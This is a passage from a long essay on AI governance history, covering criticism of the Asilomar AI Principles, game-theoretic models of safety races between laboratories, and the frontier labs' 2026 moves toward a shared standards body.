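Bill Hibbard, who had written about AI safety and attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign the principles. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) argued that the public would need to know what every advanced AI system was for and how it worked. The principles call for explanations only when AI causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. Hibbard thought advanced systems would influence people in ways too subtle for them to notice, so harm might never be discovered. He also thought that without openness, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague phrases such as "human values".

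Hibbard answered two objections to openness. The first was that it would help malicious developers. He replied that respectable companies also hide wrongdoing, as Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software, and that governments could find secret AI projects by their heavy use of processors and electricity and their need for data. He also cited Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who had said that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. The second objection was that companies would lose their competitive advantage, but Hibbard thought the stakes for humanity were higher.

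The point about algorithms is less reassuring in a race to superintelligence. Bostrom had hoped for a lead of only a few months, so a year would be a very large advantage to give away. Hibbard's case for disclosure is stronger when applied to a system's purpose and safety tests, because rivals cannot trust a promise they cannot check.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with the capability caution principle as worded, but he objected that it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, he said he worried much more about job losses and terrorists using AI than about a system "suddenly waking up" and deciding to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view. He argued that AI researchers should plan for the worst case, as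 cryptographers do, because no harm is done if they turn out to be wrong.

That reply holds only if preparation takes no attention from nearer problems, and Weld's concern was that it would. The list as a whole is a better answer to him, since only five of its 23 principles are in the longer-term group, and one of the others is that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates.

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) extends the criticism to the process. FLI chose the guests, and prominent critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru were not among them, so the people already suffering from biased or intrusive AI had little say. Blue and Hogan regard the principles as industry self-regulation that helps companies keep control of the rules. The 90% vote does not resolve this objection, since it measured agreement only among FLI's guests.

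They also compare the principles with the outcome of the geneticists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar. A year later, the US National Institutes of Health turned the scientists' recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. The AI principles had no such funder, and companies were doing much of the leading work. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this approach.

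Supporters made a more modest claim for the principles. Walsh called them "just a start", and John Havens of the engineering association IEEE told Conn that careful safety work could earn a company trust and lead to better products. If so, some companies would keep the promise out of self-interest. Hassabis later came to doubt principles fixed in advance.

### When rivals could keep the promise

A company may cut corners on safety out of fear that a less careful rival will win, so Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, oversimplified when he told Conn that doing so was "really just an act of selfishness". Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, treat the difficulty as a collective action problem, like the prisoner's dilemma that Tallinn had described in Puerto Rico. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, which companies can do while still competing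 on research.

A company should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the probability that its rival cooperates. The four payoffs are *a* if both cooperate, *b* if the company cooperates alone, *c* if it cheats a cooperating rival, and *d* if both cheat. Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

| Condition | Meaning | What can strengthen it |
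|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each thinks the other likely to cooperate (high *p*) | Openness about plans and conduct |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate (high *a*) | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little (*b* is not much worse than *a*) | Less to lose if a rival wins |
| Low advantage | Cheating a cooperating rival gains little (low *c*) | Fines, liability for harm, a wide gap between the leaders |
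| Shared downside | Both do badly if both cheat (low *d*) | Fines, liability for harm |

Signing the Asilomar principles mainly affects trust. Askell and colleagues cite the principles as an example of a statement that helps companies know what to expect of one another, though they call such commitments "admittedly still abstract".

Trust alone may not be enough, because a team can gain by cheating even when it is certain that its rival is honest. In the two-team race described earlier, a team that secretly cuts its safety level to 0.82 raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.54 and leaves its honest rival with 0.33. If both cut to 0.82, each gets 0.41. Both teams therefore prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating, but each gets a higher payoff by cheating, whatever the other does.

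A penalty of 0.06 for cheating changes this. Cheating then yields 0.48 against an honest rival and 0.35 against another cheat, so a team should keep its promise if it thinks its rival is at least about 50% likely to do the same. With a penalty of 0.1, a team does better by keeping its promise whatever its rival does. Even a small penalty can therefore make a promise credible if someone detects the cheating, but the race avoidance principle provides for neither penalties nor inspections.

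Companies also deal with one another repeatedly, which gives them a substitute for formal penalties. If a laboratory cheats, others may later refuse to share safety research with it. Askell and colleagues point out that if AI advances in a sudden leap, the winner may be so far ahead that this retaliation no longer matters. In that case, the promise is likely to be weakest just before superintelligence, when breaking it would be most dangerous. If the transition takes years, as most of the Asilomar panel expected, retaliation is a stronger deterrent.

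Other industries show how outside enforcement can help. American chemical companies and nuclear power operators set up schemes to regulate themselves, and the nuclear scheme has the better reputation. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. Companies that agree among themselves to delay products might have to show that their agreement does not break competition law.

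A more specific promise would help too. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project with suitable values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI still had to judge which projects qualified, but a rival could at least tell whether OpenAI had stopped competing. The Asilomar wording gives rivals no similar way to check whether a developer has kept its promise.

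### California's endorsement and later uses

The principles' main official success was a California resolution supporting them, which State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced in April 2018. He told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles, along with Musk and Stephen Hawking, so the well-known names helped to make the case to politicians. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* records that the Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against it in either house.

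The resolution adopted the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy but placed no duty on any company. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the resolution historic while acknowledging that the principles set no enforceable policies. In the same announcement, an FLI policy specialist said the world needed norms to counteract "dangerous race dynamics", while Kiley said the endorsement would help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI. Legislators could evidently support the principles without seeing them as a reason to compete less.

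FLI used the principles again in March 2023, in an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. As Blue and Hogan recount, the letter quoted the principle that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and said this was not happening.

That June, another Assembly member introduced a nearly identical resolution to renew California's support for the principles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) noted that they were not legally binding but considered them as relevant as in 2017. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 96*, the Assembly approved the resolution 74–0 on 14 August, and the Senate sent it to its judiciary committee nine days later. It went no further, and CalMatters lists it as failed.

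## What became of the plans for oversight and cooperation, 2015 to 2026

### The safety board meets at SpaceX

In August 2015, seven months after the Puerto Rico conference, Musk hosted a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. DeepMind's founders had made the board a condition of the sale to Google, and it gave Musk, whose own bid for DeepMind had failed, a part in overseeing the company. The main account of the meeting and the later negotiations is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), excerpted in the magazine Colossus.

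The participants reached no agreement. In December, Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to join it. Hassabis felt wronged because Musk had taken part in a body meant to oversee DeepMind and then, within four months, backed a rival.

Musk said he feared that Google would have a monopoly on advanced AI. In a 2023 television interview, he claimed that Google and DeepMind had employed about three quarters of the world's AI talent. Musk came away from the SpaceX meeting convinced that Google's executives would not accept any limits on their power, according to his former chief of staff, who is quoted in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk.

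Both complaints may be fair. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, giving a lone laboratory a rival can only increase the danger. But the model's risk figures cover only accidents. Musk also feared that Google would own a superintelligence that worked exactly as Google wished. A safety board could have addressed that fear only if it had real power over Google, and Musk evidently did not believe it would.

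### Private talks at Asilomar

By January 2017 Hassabis was looking for a stronger arrangement. According to Mallaby, he and Suleyman used the Asilomar conference to ask Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, to fund a DeepMind independent of Google. Hoffman, who had been one of OpenAI's first donors, offered $1 billion. Hassabis also talked to Google co-founder Larry Page at Asilomar, then left early to see Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on 9 January. He was privately trying to change who controlled DeepMind in the same few days that he publicly asked the leading developers to agree on safety procedures.

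Hoffman's offer of $1 billion was large for a private donor, but it would have covered less than two years of DeepMind's losses at the 2018 rate of about $570 million a year. DeepMind also depended on Google's computers. The money could give Hassabis more leverage in a negotiation with Google, but it could not replace Google's support for long.

The founders proposed to Google a 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company) and three independents. A majority would take five votes, so if the two companies disagreed, each would need two of the independents to win. Alphabet would have owned and financed DeepMind without being able to overrule it on its own.

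Such a board would have had an advantage over the Ethics Board, whose powers applied only to AGI, because directors can vote on ordinary decisions from their first meeting. But its independence would have depended on who chose the independent directors. If Alphabet appointed them, it would in effect have had six votes. Even a neutral board could not have made Alphabet keep paying for research on a scale that only a few companies could afford.

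The talks lasted for years and failed. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended them. It also reported that the founders had at one point sought a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In April 2023 Google instead merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He gained far more staff and computing power, but DeepMind was now more closely tied to Google's products. Suleyman had left by then and founded another competitor, Inflection AI, with Hoffman.

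### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The next test came in March 2023, a few weeks before the merger, when FLI called in a letter for a pause of at least six months on all systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Musk, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn signed the letter, but Hassabis refused.

The supporters argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. They wanted developers to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They also wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree to it quickly.

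This was close to what Hassabis had suggested at Asilomar, though FLI asked for only six months and he had mentioned three years. His objection seems to have been practical. In his later statements he has said that slower progress would be desirable but that laboratories can achieve it only together, and in March 2023 no body existed that could bring them together or check that they had stopped. Nor could the laboratories rely much on signatures, since Musk signed the letter but had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before FLI published it.

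Supporters of the pause answered that only a few companies owned enough specialised chips to train a system beyond GPT-4, which made a pause easier to check than most international agreements. The letter also called for government action if voluntary action failed. Hassabis also had a commercial reason to refuse, because Google was behind OpenAI and was about to put him in charge of catching up. None of the leading laboratories paused.

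That May, Hassabis did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its signatories, who included Altman and Dario Amodei, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Hassabis told The Guardian that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and that governments should not respond as slowly as they had to climate change.

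The statement was much blunter than the 2015 open letter, but its signatories took on no obligations. A laboratory head could endorse it and continue training larger models, which is one reason competitors could sign it together.

### Doubts about boards and fixed principles

After these disappointments, Hassabis told Mallaby that safety "isn't about governance structures". He also argued that people who fix principles years in advance set the wrong limits. His own experience supports him, since he had obtained a contract, a safety board and a list of 23 principles, and none of them had prevented a race.

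But none of these failures shows that a binding arrangement would not work. The safety board could not settle a dispute between powerful men, Google never agreed to the 3-3-3 board, and the Asilomar principle against cutting corners carried no penalties. Hassabis's alternative was to have responsible people in the right positions, but that protection lasts only while they keep their positions and their views.

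In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It dropped the list in February 2025. In a joint article explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

Hassabis had also signed an FLI pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's new policy did not in itself break that pledge, because a company can build military AI that leaves the decision to kill with a person, but it removed a public commitment that outsiders could have held Google to. There is a good argument for revising old rules when the world changes, but competition was one of the reasons for this revision, and a rule that gives way to competition offers little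 protection in a race.

In the same month, Hassabis warned Axios about the dangers of an AI race. He returned to the subject at Davos in January 2026, in a joint session with Amodei (World Economic Forum, 2026). He said it would be good if progress were somewhat slower than he expected, but that this would take coordination. He also said that Google DeepMind had regained leading positions on AI benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. By June he was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and a possible "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories, as the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported after he spoke there. He called for regulation nimble enough to keep up.

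### Hassabis's plan of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In it he described the laboratories as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away. In 2015 he and his co-founders had expected the work to take a generation. He now thought that researchers were not giving themselves the time they needed.

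He proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that the brokerage industry pays for and a federal agency oversees. It would work in stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any developer with a model above the threshold counts as a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it publishes its models for others to download.
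2. These laboratories voluntarily submit new models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body and government laboratories test the models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. They revise the tests about every three months.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, they become compulsory, and a model that fails cannot go on sale in the United States.
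5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

The plan is a governance structure, so Hassabis had not given up on such structures entirely. Its quarterly revisions also address his objection to principles fixed years ahead. The plan supplies most of what the Asilomar race avoidance principle lacked, including a way to identify which developers matter, someone to check them and a serious penalty. A small penalty was enough to make honesty the better strategy in the two-team race, and losing the American market would be a very large one.

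Thirty days for testing is much less ambitious than the three years he had been willing to contemplate in 2017. The tests also apply only to models that a company intends to release, so a laboratory would not have to submit its best system if it kept that system to itself and used it to develop the next one. Many people expect an intelligence explosion to begin this way. Hassabis's provision for a slowdown could cover this case, but he did not specify who would order one or what evidence they would need.

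He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, and hoped to see the body at work "before year-end". The administration had helped his case in June, when it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Even a company that disliked regulation might prefer a known test to such a negotiation. Fortune (2026) judged the idea politically astute.

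His rivals were moving in the same direction. Amodei wanted a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had now all put similar diagnoses in writing. Employees went further in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 people who worked at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They said every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, as Hassabis had argued at Asilomar.

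Three weeks after publishing his plan, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced on 5 August, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Hassabis would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory. According to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), Hassabis said that AGI was "close at hand" and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on its wider development. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, placed the change in the context of delayed models and a series of prominent departures. His new role gave Hassabis more time to argue for cooperation but less direct control over how fast Google's laboratory moved.

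### The laboratories agree to slow down in principle

On 12 September 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat to humanity, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI progress. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the essay's three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian governments into the arrangement.

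Musk and Altman endorsed the essay within hours. That evening Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This was the closest the heads of rival laboratories had come to the agreement he had described in 2017, but they agreed only on a direction, and none of them had said how much they would slow down.

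Amodei acknowledged that the plan had a limit, because Chinese projects would overtake the American companies if they slowed down by more than their lead over China. This is Bostrom's argument for a comfortable lead, applied to countries. In the model, an agreement among the American companies would still help. If the leading laboratory is 0.1 ahead of its nearest American rival and 0.4 ahead of the best Chinese one, with an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, equal to its lead over the nearest rival. If the American laboratories act as one team, their lead is 0.4 and so is their safety level. The chance of disaster then falls from 90% to 60%, but it remains high because of the competition with China.

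David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that slowing down would help adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, people would know they only wanted rules that suited them. His suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can often afford regulation more easily than small ones. His test is less fair, because a company that slows down alone takes all of the loss while its rivals share the benefit. The companies could still have easily met part of his challenge by admitting outside evaluators, which does not require anyone else's consent.

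*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) identified the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as further obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to sell shares to the public, though Altman said OpenAI would not do so that year because it had too much safety work to do.

### A standards body without the government

Practical cooperation had begun before that weekend. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the companies were also working on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Hassabis's July essay had prompted those talks,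 according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). This is the clearest case of rival laboratories acting on one of his proposals.

The result was weaker than his proposal. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead with a safety group without government oversight. They had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order had stalled in the White House. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the journalist 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

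The companies provisionally called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The table compares their plan with the one Hassabis had published ten weeks earlier.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Federal oversight and help with testing | No oversight |
| Testing before release | Voluntary, then compulsory | Support for outside testers; no decision on running its own tests |
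| Penalty for failing | Exclusion from the US market once tests are compulsory | Not settled |
| Developers covered | All above a capability threshold | Membership not settled; Meta probably outside the first round |
| Slowing development | The body could coordinate it | Not among the reported tasks |

The planned tasks were still useful. The body would set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify independent auditors and specify how laboratories should keep promises they had already made. The last task would address a weakness of the Asilomar principles, which referred to safety standards that nobody had written.

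Enforcement was the main gap. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies took FINRA as their model but had not said what powers the new body would have. FINRA can discipline brokers because American law requires most of them to belong to it and a federal agency backs it. Without similar backing, a laboratory that disliked a ruling could leave. Askell and colleagues had pointed to the same difference when comparing self-regulation in the nuclear and chemical industries.

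Meta would probably not join the first round, which was a related problem because a large developer outside the rules could gain from any delay the members accepted. According to 李, some people in the industry feared instead that the founders would use the standards to keep out competitors, especially developers of open models. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group set up by the same three companies and Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies just to answer public concern. The three companies hoped to launch the new organisation by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.
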